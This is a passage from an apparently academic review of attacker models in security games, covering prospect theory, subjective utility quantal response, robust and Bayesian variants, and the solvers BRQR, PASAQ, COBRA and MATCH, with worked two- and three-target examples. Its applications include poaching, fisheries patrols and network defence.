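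Abbasi and colleagues conclude that probability weighting matters but runs in the opposite direction from what prospect theory predicts. Their evidence that it matters is weaker than this suggests. Distorting the coverage probabilities cut the error by only 3.5%, and a t-test found no significant difference between even their best model and plain SUQR with two sets of weights (p = 0.43). The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, clearly favours the distorted version, by about 79 points. But if the calculation treats all of a player's moves as independent, as such fits usually do, that gap overstates the evidence.

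The shape of the curve is also uncertain, because the same people's moves produced either shape depending on the rest of the model. In the power version of Luce's ratio rule, the same family of curves fit best with a γ of 0.6, which bends the curve the standard way. That model used a player's coverage estimate updated by his latest sighting of an officer, not the long-run average.

The curve in SUQR also doesn't necessarily show what people believe. A player who read 30% as exactly 30% but found that level of risk disproportionately off-putting would produce the same bend. Players lost no stars when they met an officer, so the game couldn't test ordinary loss aversion. Still, Abbasi and colleagues cite an earlier lottery study that also found an S-shaped curve, and the same shape appears in security games with repeated attacks.

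### Prospect theory in cyber defence

In computer security, researchers have applied prospect theory more often to defenders than to attackers. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) and *BASCPS* (2020) both study defenders who divide a budget among the steps that an intruder could take through a network. Each defender misjudges the probability that an attack on a step will succeed, according to a curve proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec:

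w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here α is unrelated to the α in the value function. The defender sees probabilities correctly when α is 1, but when α is 0.5, they see a 5% chance as 18% and a 90% chance as 72%. The models take this curve, which has the standard shape, from the psychological literature. Abdallah (2022), in *Effects of Behavioral Decision-Making in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Security Resource Allocation*, develops the same approach and adds a study with human participants, but they also played the defender, choosing its investments.

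An experiment with human defenders shows how hard it is to identify prospect theory from behaviour alone. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 software and IT workers protect one of six points in a network in each of 40 rounds, against an attacking program that learned from its own results. After a successful defence, participants chose the same point again 36% of the time in one version of the game and 27% in the other. After a failure, they did so 13% and 8% of the time, below the roughly 17% expected from random choice. Aref and colleagues call this consistent with prospect theory, because people give losses extra weight. They acknowledge that a habit of repeating what worked and dropping what failed predicts the same pattern, and they did not estimate a probability weighting curve or a degree of loss aversion.

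Research on attackers has less evidence to draw on. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) includes simulated prospect-theory attackers in its tests on 90 randomly generated cybersecurity games. These tests can show whether a defender's algorithm copes with such an opponent, but they don't provide evidence about whether hackers behave that way.

In *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025) studied professional penetration testers who spent two days breaking into a simulated company network and kept notes. The researchers used a language model to search the notes for techniques that preserve an intruder's access, such as altering how a system checks passwords. They treated heavy use of these techniques as a sign of loss aversion, on the theory that an intruder who hates losing access will work harder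 to keep it.

Participants who described themselves as less inclined to take risks used more measures to secure their access, but the correlation of −0.43 was not significant (p = 0.065). Their susceptibility to the framing of losses, which is closer to what prospect theory is about, had almost no relationship with their use of these measures. A regression found a significant effect of risk-taking (p = 0.045), but the regression as a whole was not significant. The sample was also very small. Hans and colleagues report 17 participants, although the degrees of freedom in their regression imply 19. Securing access is also standard practice for competent intruders, regardless of how they feel about losses.

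*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes a defensive program that monitors an intruder and updates its estimates of five biases, including loss aversion. The program rates each of the intruder's techniques by its risk of detection and treats loss aversion as a general preference for less risky actions. It therefore would not distinguish a hacker who is merely cautious from one who feels losses more than equal gains.

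## Attackers who follow a weighted sum of cues (subjective utility)

The attackers of quantal response and prospect theory both multiply. Each takes what he could win or lose at a target and weights it by how likely it is, correctly or not. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed an attacker who skips the multiplication. He scores each target by adding up what he can see about it:

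score = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

The reward and penalty are the attacker's own. The score replaces the expected payoff in the logit rule, so the probability that he attacks a target is proportional to exp(score). This is the basic form of subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), which the metro study adapted. The term "subjective utility" comes from an older idea in decision research that each person evaluates options in his own way.

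SUQR needs no separate λ because doubling all three weights would have the same effect as doubling λ. Nguyen and colleagues therefore fix λ at 1.

### The first weights

Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people in ten online games, each with eight targets and three guards. They used maximum likelihood, meaning they looked for the weights that made the observed choices most probable. Sinha, Kar and Tambe point out in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) that SUQR is equivalent to conditional logistic regression, a standard statistical tool for studying choices.

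The resulting weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Penalties are negative numbers, so the positive weight on penalty means that a heavier penalty deters attackers.

The raw sizes of the weights are misleading, because coverage only runs from 0 to 1 while the payoffs ran from −10 to 10. Ten percentage points of extra coverage lower a target's score by 0.985, which a reward 2.7 points higher or a penalty 6.6 points milder would offset. Even a nine-point difference in reward, nearly the largest these games allowed, offsets only 34 percentage points of coverage.

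In the example game, SUQR and ordinary quantal response agree when the guard splits her time evenly. The only difference between the targets is then the four points of reward, and SUQR sends 81% of attackers to A. Quantal response with λ = 0.76 sends 82%. At the strong Stackelberg coverage of 0.625 and 0.375, the two models come apart:

| Target | Coverage | Reward | Penalty | Score | Share of attacks |
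|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.16 | 2.96 | −0.30 | −3.50 | 27% |
| B | −3.69 | 1.48 | −0.30 | −2.51 | 73% |

Quantal response predicts an even split between A and B here. Under SUQR, the lighter guard at B counts for 2.46 in B's favor, while the bigger reward at A counts for only 1.48 in A's favor, so the attacker is more likely to choose B. The defender prefers an attack on B, so her expected payoff is −1.84 instead of the −2.125 under quantal response.

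The defender does worse at the unguarded target C. If C also carries a penalty of 2, SUQR sends 91% of attackers there, against 22% under quantal response with λ = 0.76. She loses 20 from each of those attacks, so her expected payoff falls to about −18. The 91% seems too high for a prize of only 1, and a target with no guard at all may lie outside the range where these weights work. Still, leaving C unguarded does seem risky, because an attacker who mostly looks for missing guards will find the targets left unguarded under the standard theory.

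### Why add a probability to a payoff?

The formula is odd as a theory of what a target is worth. The penalty lowers the score of C, even though C is unguarded and an attacker there would never incur it. The reward also raises the score of a target that is certain to be guarded, where no attacker can win it.

The formula also leaves out how payoffs and odds interact. Suppose every reward in the example game rises by 10. Meeting a guard now means missing a much bigger prize, so an attacker who calculates expected payoffs cares more about coverage. With coverage of 0.625 at A and 0.375 at B, his expected payoffs become 5.5 at A and 8 at B, so he should prefer B. Under SUQR, both scores rise by 3.7, so the split stays at 73% to 27%.

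Nguyen and colleagues admit that the form is unconventional and suggest that people may be using simple heuristics. They cite the psychologists Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes on how well simple combinations of features predict. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed research in which weighted sums predicted outcomes such as university grades better than experts' intuition did. He found that the weights need not be optimal and that equal weights often do well. One of his examples compared how often couples had sex with how often they argued (retold in Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). In a small sample, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse.

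This is good evidence that an analyst can predict with a weighted sum, but not that attackers decide with one, because the couples did not work out their happiness by subtraction. The lens model, which De Nittis and Trovò name as the motivation for SUQR, is a closer precedent. It describes a person's judgement itself as a weighted combination of the cues they can observe.

A weighted sum might also fit because the attackers are roughly calculating expected payoffs. The expected-payoff formula multiplies payoffs by probabilities, but a weighted sum can approximate it over a limited range. For example, a mid-range target might have a reward of 5.5, a penalty of −5.5 and coverage of 0.375, the average when three guards protect eight targets. Near those values, ten more percentage points of coverage reduce the attacker's expected payoff by 1.1 points. One more point of reward adds 0.625, and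 a penalty one point milder adds 0.375. Multiplying these slopes by λ gives the weights an analyst might expect if the attacker followed ordinary quantal response.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights again for people with a background in Israeli military intelligence, and for online players facing 24 targets and nine guards. They also fitted ordinary quantal response to the experts' choices and got a λ of 0.91, which the last row of the table uses:

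| | Coverage | Reward | Penalty | Reward that offsets ten points of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weights, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Online players, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Expected payoff near a middling target | −10.0 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.8 |

The experts' weights are close to those in the last row, so a noisy calculation of expected payoff could have produced very similar weights. Relative to reward, the other two groups gave coverage about 1.5 times the weight that expected payoff would. The comparison is rough, because a different mid-range target would give different slopes, and because defenders tend to put guards where the rewards are, which can distort fitted weights. Still, it suggests that SUQR is closer to quantal response than the formulas make it look, and that it differs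 mostly by giving coverage more weight.

### The defender's payoffs

The players in these games could also see the defender's reward and penalty at each target, so a second version of SUQR adds both to the sum. The five weights from the same ten games were −8.23 for coverage, 0.28 and 0.12 for the attacker's reward and penalty, and 0.07 and 0.09 for the defender's.

The last two have a surprising sign. A terrorist who wants to do damage should prefer targets where the defender loses a lot, which would make the weight on her penalty negative. The fitted weight is positive, as if players were slightly reluctant to hurt her. In the example game, the defender loses 6 fewer points from an attack on B than from one on A when the target is unguarded, and the five-feature version predicts that 81% of attackers will choose B at equilibrium coverage.

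Players were probably not being kind to the defender, since nothing in the game gave them a reason to spare her. Her payoffs helped determine the coverage that players faced, and with only ten games to learn from, fitting the model can easily attribute the effect of one feature to another. The longer formula also predicted choices in new games no better than the shorter one, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the three features.

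### An extra pull towards the least-guarded target

Yang and colleagues had already tried a smaller change that gives coverage more influence. Their attacker still calculates expected payoffs, but he is also drawn to whichever target has the least protection. They call the model quantal response with rank-related expected utility (QRRU), and it makes the probability of an attack on target i proportional to

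exp(λᵤUᵢ + λₛSᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 for the target with the lowest coverage and 0 for every other target. The idea comes from theories in which people give extra attention to extreme outcomes. Yang and colleagues estimated λᵤ at 0.6 and λₛ at 0.77 from the 35 games they had also used to fit prospect theory. Having the lowest coverage therefore multiplies a target's weight by 2.2, the same effect as adding 1.3 points to its expected payoff. The model predicts that B gets 68% of the attacks at equilibrium coverage in the example game, close to SUQR's 73%.

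SUQR's predictions change smoothly with coverage, but QRRU gives the whole bonus to one target, so a small change in coverage can shift its predictions sharply. With coverage of 50.1% on A and 49.9% on B, QRRU predicts that 60% of attackers choose A. If the defender swaps the two coverage levels, the prediction rises to 88%. People looking at eight targets on a screen may well notice which one has the lowest coverage, but few are likely to react to a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

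To test whether the extra term was useful, Yang and colleagues had 80 people play four new sets of payoffs. In two of them, the defender would lose at least 6 points if an attack succeeded on the target she guards least under ordinary quantal response. More than 10% of players attacked that target when she used the ordinary strategy. Nobody did when she used the QRRU strategy, which guards it more heavily, and she scored significantly better. In the other two sets, she would lose only 1 point from a successful attack on the least-guarded target, and the strategies performed about equally well. The researchers had picked these payoffs from the ten sets, out of a thousand random ones, where the strategies differed most, so most games would show a smaller gain.

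### Attackers with different weights

A single set of weights describes an average attacker. Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, fitted separate weights for each of about 760 people, who had each played 25 to 30 games. In games left out of the fitting, the model with shared weights typically gave a 19% probability to the choice a person actually made. With that person's own weights, the probability rose to 32%.

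The weights varied enormously, with a plotted range for coverage from −100 to 50, where a positive weight means that a person seemed to seek out guards. Some of that spread must be noise, because 25 or 30 choices are few for estimating three weights. Someone who happened to pick the least-guarded target every time, for example, would get an almost unlimited negative weight on coverage. But the differences in weights also improved predictions for new games, which noise alone would not have done.

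Yang, Ford and colleagues therefore treat each poacher's three weights as a random draw from a three-dimensional normal distribution. In this Bayesian version of SUQR, the defender chooses the coverage with the best average payoff over the distribution. Planning against an attacker with the average weights can give a different result. Suppose half of the attackers in the example game have a coverage weight of −4.85 and the other half −14.85, which average to the original −9.85. At equilibrium coverage, 43% of the first group and 90% of the second attack B, which is 67% of all attackers. If every attacker had the average weight, 73% would attack B.

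The mixture also eases ordinary quantal response's problem with near-identical targets. If rangers close off the richest site in a park, the mixture predicts that the poachers who care most about reward will mostly move to the next richest, while ordinary quantal response predicts that poachers will spread across the remaining sites in proportion to earlier attacks.

In *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS*, Haskell, Kar and colleagues (2014) designed US Coast Guard patrols against illegal fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico. They reject the use of a distribution over the crews' weights, arguing that there was too little data to estimate one. Their robust version of SUQR needs only a set of weights that the crews might plausibly have. For each possible patrol, the defender finds the weights in the set that would hurt her most, then picks the patrol whose worst case is best. With the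 two groups in the example game, equilibrium coverage is worth −1.91 to a Bayesian defender who thinks the groups are equally common. A robust defender values it at −2.21, which is what she would get if every attacker belonged to the group that cares less about guards.

*Addressing Scalability and Robustness in Security Games with Multiple Boundedly Rational Adversaries* (Brown, Haskell and Tambe, 2014) extends the worst-case approach to larger patrol problems in the same fishery.

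Both ways of handling mixed populations need weights for individual attackers, which are hard to get outside a laboratory. A captured poacher may reveal where he set all his snares, but most snares can't be traced to whoever set them. Haskell and colleagues estimate a separate set of three weights from each incursion. Many different sets of weights would make a single choice likely, so the estimate depends heavily on the limits the analyst sets in advance.

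In simulations by Haskell and colleagues, the robust patrols did best, and patrols based on the first published weights did worst, behind even a strategy with no attacker model. However, they scored each patrol by its worst case over the possible crews, which is what the robust method maximises. The published weights also came from a very different setting, a game with eight targets and payoffs in points, while the simulated Gulf had 625 cells and payoffs based on fish.

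### What a weight stands for

Nguyen and colleagues note that their three sets of weights rank the features in the same order, with coverage first, then reward, then penalty. But a defender needs more than the order, because the sizes of the weights change the predictions. At equilibrium coverage in the example game, the model predicts that 73% of attackers choose B with the first weights, 64% with the experts' weights and 85% with the weights from the larger game. To judge which prediction would hold for a new group of attackers, she would have to know why attackers give coverage so much weight.

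People may dislike getting caught for its own sake, beyond the points they lose. That dislike should carry over reasonably well to another game with similar people, though it might be weaker or stronger in a professional criminal.

Or they may misread the odds, so that 40% looks like 55%. The weight would then depend on how the attacker learns the coverage. Players in these experiments read exact percentages off a screen, but a poacher who watches rangers leave their post has no such figures.

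The weight may also reflect something that nobody measured. Rangers patrol where they expect animals, so if the analyst's map of the animals is poor, heavy patrols will mark the good hunting grounds and coverage will appear to attract poachers. A fit could then produce a positive coverage weight. De Nittis and Trovò report a positive weight for a later series of experiments, but those players had accurate information, so that result must have another explanation.

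A stand-in can predict well as long as the defender doesn't change her coverage. Sinha and colleagues make this clear with a more general form of SUQR, in which each target has its own constant cᵢ and the probability of an attack is proportional to exp(w₁xᵢ + cᵢ). The constant absorbs everything about the target that doesn't change, including features the analyst doesn't know about.

Suppose 73% of attacks in the example game go to B, and the defender has only ever used coverage of 0.625 on A and 0.375 on B. A coverage weight of −9.85 fits this perfectly if A's constant is 1.48 higher than B's. A coverage weight of zero fits equally well if B's constant is 0.98 higher for some unknown reason. If the defender then moves ten percentage points of coverage from A to B, the first model predicts that B's share will drop to 27%, and the second predicts that it will stay at 73%. She could not have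 distinguished the two models from attacks under the old coverage, however many she observed.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the data must show how attackers respond to a variety of coverages, and that many attacks against only a few coverages are not enough. Varying the coverage would expose a stand-in that does not change when the guards move. It would not separate a dislike of guards from a misreading of the odds, because both change an attacker's choices when coverage changes. To separate those, an experimenter would have to keep the odds the same and change how people learn them.

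## Computing the defender's strategy, with an attacker model and without one

An attacker model predicts where attacks will fall under a given coverage. The defender can use such a model to find the coverage under which the predicted attacks hurt her least. Alternatively, she can use a robust method, which limits the damage from attacker deviations without predicting them.

### The objective against a quantal attacker

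The defender's expected payoff is her payoff from an attack on each target, averaged over the attacker's choice probabilities. If he follows quantal response, she therefore wants the coverage that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢUᵢᵈ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(λUᵢᵃ)

The best coverage her guards can provide is the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium.

Moving guards changes this fraction in two ways. More coverage at A reduces the defender's loss from an attack there and sends some attackers to B. The following figures for the example game use λ = 0.76, which Yang and colleagues estimated from people's choices in an earlier experiment. Raising the coverage of A from 0 to 0.1 improves the defender's payoff by 1.01. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 improves it by 1.27, because by then attackers have started to leave A. After that the gains shrink, and her payoff peaks at −1.86 when the coverage of A is about 0.71.

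A function whose gains grow before they shrink is not concave. A program that climbs a concave function until it can climb no further has found the highest point, but a function that isn't concave may have several peaks, and the program can stop on a low one. The example game has a single peak, but nobody can check by eye whether a game with a hundred targets does too.

### Starting again from random points

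The simplest remedy is to climb many times. Yang and colleagues call their version Best Response to Quantal Response (BRQR):

1. Pick a random coverage that the available guards could provide.
2. Run a standard solver from there until it reaches a peak.
3. Keep the result if it beats the best one so far.
4. Go back to the first step, and stop after 300 rounds.

Running more rounds makes it more likely that one of them finds the global maximum, but BRQR never proves that one has. The same search works for the model in which the attacker is especially drawn to the least-guarded target. The program runs BRQR for each target in turn, under the assumption that this target is the least guarded, and keeps the best answer.

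Poor local maxima may be less common in practice than the theory allows. Rahman and colleagues ran each experiment from fifty random starts, on networks of up to 16 computers and devices. In each experiment, 49 or 50 starts converged, and repeated runs agreed on the defender's payoff to within 0.01. The largest network took under a second to solve. These games are small, though, and any decoy can go on any machine. BRQR does not handle guards who must follow fixed routes or schedules.

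### PASAQ and the Coast Guard

Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, gets around the fraction by replacing one hard question with a series of easier ones. For any payoff r, the defender can achieve at least r if some feasible coverage satisfies

Σᵢ wᵢ(Uᵢᵈ − r) ≥ 0

This is the original objective with both sides multiplied by Σᵢ wᵢ, which is always positive. The advantage is that the fraction is gone, and each term in the sum depends on the coverage of one target only. The best payoff then comes from a binary search:

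1. Start with a payoff the defender can certainly get, such as the one from equal coverage, and one she can't exceed, her largest reward.
2. Set r halfway between them.
3. Find the coverage that makes the sum as large as possible.
4. If the sum is at least zero, r is achievable and becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise it becomes the new upper limit.
5. Repeat from the second step until the limits are close enough.

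In the example game with λ = 0.76, the limits start at −3.46 and 1. The first midpoint, −1.23, is not achievable, but the second, −2.35, is. After nine rounds, the limits are less than 0.01 apart.

The third step is still nonlinear, because each weight falls exponentially as coverage rises. Yang offers two ways to handle this. GOSAQ (Global Optimal Strategy Against Quantal response) changes the variables, describing each target by the fraction of its unguarded weight that remains instead of by its coverage. At A, for example, coverage of 0.1 leaves 47% of the weight. With these variables, any local optimum is also the global optimum, so a solver can find the best answer in a reasonable time. Yang proves that the result is as close to the optimum as the user wants.

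That guarantee holds only if guards can go anywhere. If they must follow schedules, the coverage must be a mixture of the allowed schedules. This constraint is linear in the coverages, but the change of variables makes it nonlinear, so the problem can again have local maxima that are not global.

PASAQ (Piecewise linear Approximation of optimal Strategy Against Quantal response) keeps the original coverages and approximates the curves instead. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal segments and joins the curve's endpoints in each segment with a straight line. With five segments, the line for target A gives a remaining weight of 61% at coverage 0.1, well above the true 47%. The figure is exact with ten segments because 0.1 then falls on a boundary, where the line meets the curve.

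The segments must fill in order, because coverage has to reach 0.2 before it can extend from 0.2 to 0.4. PASAQ therefore adds binary variables (0 or 1) that keep each segment empty until the one before it is full. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of problem for which good commercial software exists. Schedules are easy to include because they only add more linear equations.

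The US Coast Guard's patrol planner PROTECT, which randomises patrols in Boston harbour, uses PASAQ. Rahman and colleagues call PROTECT the first use of quantal response in the field. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, by An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), describes the system.

PASAQ also suits subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), because a target's weight still falls exponentially with its coverage, only at a different rate. Prospect theory needs a different program because its attacker always picks the target with the highest score. Yang and colleagues again approximate with straight lines, using five for the probability weighting curve, which keeps the error in the probability weights to 0.03 or less.

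Everything above concerns attackers who choose only once. In a sequential game, the attacker acts several times and the defender can react in between, as when an intruder moves from machine to machine in a computer network. Finding a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium in such games is NP-hard, even when they are zero-sum. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only moderately with their size, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Large sequential games therefore need approximations that are not guaranteed to be both fast and accurate.

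### Fitting the model to the defender's payoff

These algorithms take the attacker model as given. The usual procedure is to fit the model to past attacks as accurately as possible and then compute the coverage. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) argues that accuracy is the wrong goal, because some errors in the model change the coverage a lot and others don't change it at all.

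They illustrate this with three targets, one guard and a perfectly rational attacker. A successful attack gains him 0.4, 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the target, and the defender loses 1 whichever target he hits. Neither side gains or loses anything if the guard is at the attacked target. The best coverage is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the defender believes the attacker's values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, she chooses exactly this coverage, although she is badly wrong about all three targets. If she believes they are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, which is far more accurate, she moves 0.06 of the guard's time to the third target. The attacker then hits one of the first two, now covered only 0.47 of the time, and her expected loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

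The example's result depends on the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is best for the defender. At the coverage the example treats as best, all three targets are worth 0.2 to the attacker. If he instead splits his attacks evenly, the defender loses 0.67 on average, and she does better with the more accurate estimate.

Estimates with equal errors can lead to different losses for the defender, even without ties. Suppose two targets are worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the attacker, and a successful attack on either would again do the defender equal harm. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 are exactly as wrong as estimates of 0.7 and 0.3. If she uses the first pair, she covers the targets equally, he attacks the more valuable one, and she loses 0.5. If she uses the second, she covers them at 0.7 and 0.3, he attacks the less protected one, and she loses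 0.7. A procedure that rates estimates only by the size of their errors would rate the two pairs as equally good.

Perrault and colleagues therefore train the model directly on the defender's payoff. A neural network predicts how attractive each target is from the target's features. A solver computes the defender's best coverage against that prediction, and the researchers estimate the payoff of this coverage against the attacker in the data. They then adjust the network to increase the estimated payoff.

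Two steps in this loop are hard. The first is predicting what the attacker would do under a new coverage from records that only show attacks under the old one. SUQR makes this possible because coverage has its own term in the score. If the analyst knows the weight on coverage, she can subtract the old coverage's effect from the observed attack rates to find how attractive each target is, then add the new coverage's effect. Randomness in the attacker's choices helps, since a perfectly rational attacker would reveal only his favourite target.

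The other difficulty is calculating how the best coverage shifts when the prediction changes slightly, because the objective isn't concave. Perrault and colleagues approximate the objective near the solver's answer with a quadratic function, for which this calculation is standard.

They tested the method on choices that people had made in Nguyen and colleagues' games. The network trained on payoff had a prediction error 2% to 20% higher than one trained on accuracy, but it led to better coverage. The improvement was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with eight. Simulations suggested that coverage improved because the network's errors were smaller at targets that mattered to the defender's payoff and larger at the rest. In the simulations, the usual procedure caught up as data accumulated, so the method is most useful to a defender who has seen few attacks.

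However, no person faced the new coverages. Perrault and colleagues calculated the payoffs by assuming that attackers follow SUQR with a coverage weight of −8.23, and the training relied on the same assumption. The test shows that the method works if attackers respond to coverage in that way. The weight still has to come from data in which the coverage varied.

*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* drops the attacker's decision rule altogether. A neural network learns to predict the defender's payoff directly from her coverage, and an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best strategies so far, searches for the coverage with the highest predicted payoff. This method needs a lot of data. For each game, the network learned from 5,000 randomly chosen strategies, each labelled with its exact expected payoff against a simulated attacker.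 A real agency might try a handful of patrol policies in a year, and would see individual attacks rather than average payoffs.

### COBRA: guarding against near-best choices

A defender with little data may prefer not to predict the attacker's mistakes. The most cautious option is worst-case play, or maximin, in which she ignores his preferences and maximises her lowest payoff across the targets. In the example game, this means covering A with probability 0.714, so that an attack on either target gives her −1.86.

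COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption), from Pita and colleagues' 2010 paper, is less pessimistic. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target worth nearly as much to him as the best one, with ε setting how near it has to be. Among those targets, the defender prepares for the one that hurts her most:

maximise the smallest Uᵢᵈ among the targets with Uᵢᵃ > U* − ε

Here U* is the attacker's highest expected payoff under the coverage in question.

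In the example game, once the coverage x of A passes 0.625, B is worth 16x − 10 more to the attacker than A is. If ε is 0.5, the defender needs x = 0.656 to make the gap that wide. She can then disregard A, and an attack on B gives her −1.625. She gives up 0.125 to be safe from an attacker who misses differences of less than half a point.

At ε = 0, COBRA reduces to the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, including its favourable tie-breaking. As ε grows, the defender's guaranteed payoff falls or stays the same. Pita and colleagues prove that COBRA becomes worst-case play once ε is more than twice the largest absolute payoff in the game. In the example game, this happens at a much lower value, about 1.43. In zero-sum games, the value of ε makes no difference because the defender gains whatever the attacker loses by a mistake.

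COBRA's other parameter, α, concerns what the attacker sees. Psychologists have found that people who know little about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and move away from that starting point only slowly. This is called anchoring. If the defender can post her guard at either of two targets, COBRA assumes that the attacker perceives the coverage of A as

α × 0.5 + (1 − α)x

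With α = 0.2, the attacker sees a coverage of 0.625 on A as 0.6. A then seems worth 2 to him and B 1.6, so he attacks A and the defender gets −2.75. She has to raise the true coverage to 0.656 for him to see it as 0.625. This happens to be the same coverage as with ε = 0.5, although this attacker optimises perfectly and is only misinformed. Pita and colleagues suggest a low α for an attacker who watches the guards often and a high one for an attacker who seldom does.

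### MATCH: limiting the loss from each mistake

COBRA's weakness is that it disregards any target whose value to the attacker is more than ε below that of his best target. In the earlier example, a successful attack on target C gains the attacker 1 and makes the defender lose 20. We now also assume that he loses 2 if a guard catches him there. With ε = 0.5, B is worth 1.94 to the attacker and an unguarded C is worth 1. The difference of 0.94 exceeds ε, so COBRA disregards C and leaves it unguarded. An attacker slightly more careless than ε allows can then attack C, and the defender loses 20.

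In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the cutoff with a sliding scale. Their method, MATCH, looks for the coverage that supports the highest possible planned payoff γ for the defender, subject to this condition at every target i:

γ − Uᵢᵈ ≤ β(U* − Uᵢᵃ)

The left side is how far the defender would fall short of her plan if the attacker chose target i. The right side is β times what he would lose by choosing i instead of his best option. If β is 2, she accepts a shortfall of at most twice his loss, and if it is 0.5, at most half. A small mistake by the attacker can therefore hurt her less than a large one can.

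In the example game, the planned payoff is the defender's payoff from an attack on B, 1 − 4x. An attack on A would lower her payoff by 10 − 14x and the attacker's by 16x − 10. The condition holds when x is at least (10 + 10β)/(14 + 16β), and she chooses the lowest such value because extra coverage of A weakens B. For β = 1 this value is 0.667, and a switch from B to A would lower each side's payoff by 0.67.

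With β = 0, the defender accepts no shortfall and MATCH gives the worst-case coverage of 0.714. As β grows, the condition stops binding except where targets tie, and the coverage approaches 0.625, its value in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

MATCH is a mixed-integer linear program with no exponentials, so it runs much faster than BRQR. Pita and colleagues kept β at 1 in their experiments with people and left the choice of a better value to later work. In those experiments, MATCH usually did at least as well as BRQR.

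β compares the defender's points with the attacker's, so a value of 1 is not neutral. If all her payoffs doubled and nothing else in the game changed, β would also have to double to give the same coverage. The ε in COBRA depends on the payoff scale too, because it is in the attacker's units. Both methods also need the attacker's payoffs, which the defender may know no better than his λ, and only worst-case play works without them.

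### The methods side by side

The table gives the defender's expected payoff in the two-target game for each coverage (rows) against each attacker (columns). SUQR uses Nguyen and colleagues' first set of weights.

| Method | Coverage of A | Perfectly rational attacker | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | SUQR | Every attack hits A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.625 | −1.50 | −2.13 | −1.84 | −2.75 |
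| Best against SUQR | 0.66 | −1.64 | −1.94 | −1.76 | −2.40 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.667 | −1.67 | −1.92 | −1.76 | −2.33 |
| Best against quantal response | 0.71 | −1.84 | −1.86 | −1.84 | −1.90 |
| Worst-case play | 0.714 | −1.86 | −1.86 | −1.86 | −1.86 |

All the alternatives move coverage towards A by less than a tenth of the guard's time. MATCH and the best response to SUQR are nearly the same strategy, although MATCH makes no prediction about the attacker. Against a quantal responder, worst-case play, which ignores the attacker's preferences, does only about 0.002 worse than the strategy that models him correctly.

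Two targets leave little room for the methods to differ. With C in the game, they come apart:

| Method | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of C | Perfectly rational attacker | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | −1.50 | −6.07 |
| COBRA, ε = 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.344 | 0 | −1.63 | −6.03 |
| Best against quantal response | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | −2.84 | −3.27 |
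| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | −3.00 | −3.67 |
| Worst-case play | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 | −5.77 | −4.79 |

A defender who plans for a quantal response attacker puts more than a third of her guard on C and nearly halves her losses against that attacker. MATCH gets most of the same benefit without knowing λ, but puts more than half of the guard on a target that few attackers want. Worst-case play protects C so heavily that a perfectly rational attacker does great damage at A. COBRA with a small ε gives almost no benefit here, because the harmful attacks are on targets outside its cutoff.

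Planning for an attacker who makes mistakes leaves the defender worse off if he turns out to be perfectly rational. Against him, her best response to quantal response earns 1.34 points less than the equilibrium strategy. Whether she should accept that loss depends on how often real attackers would choose something like C, which no algorithm can determine.

### What a tie costs

In the two-target game, the equilibrium strategy earns −2.125 against the quantal attacker instead of −1.5, because he splits his attacks evenly between the tied targets.

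Rahman and colleagues prove a general version of this in an August 2026 study. If the defender uses her strong Stackelberg coverage and λ grows without limit, so that the attacker becomes nearly perfect, her payoff approaches the plain average of her payoffs at all the tied targets. The equilibrium calculation uses the highest of those payoffs instead. The difference, 0.625 in the example, remains however rational the attacker becomes, unless he is perfectly rational and breaks ties in her favour.

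A slight shift of coverage is not enough for the defender to steer a noisy attacker to B, because the gap she needs between his expected payoffs at the two targets is proportional to 1/λ. To send nine attacks in ten to B at λ = 0.76, she would have to make B worth 2.89 more to him than A. That requires coverage of 0.81 at A, which leaves B so exposed that her expected payoff from an attack there is −2.22, worse than under the split she was trying to avoid.

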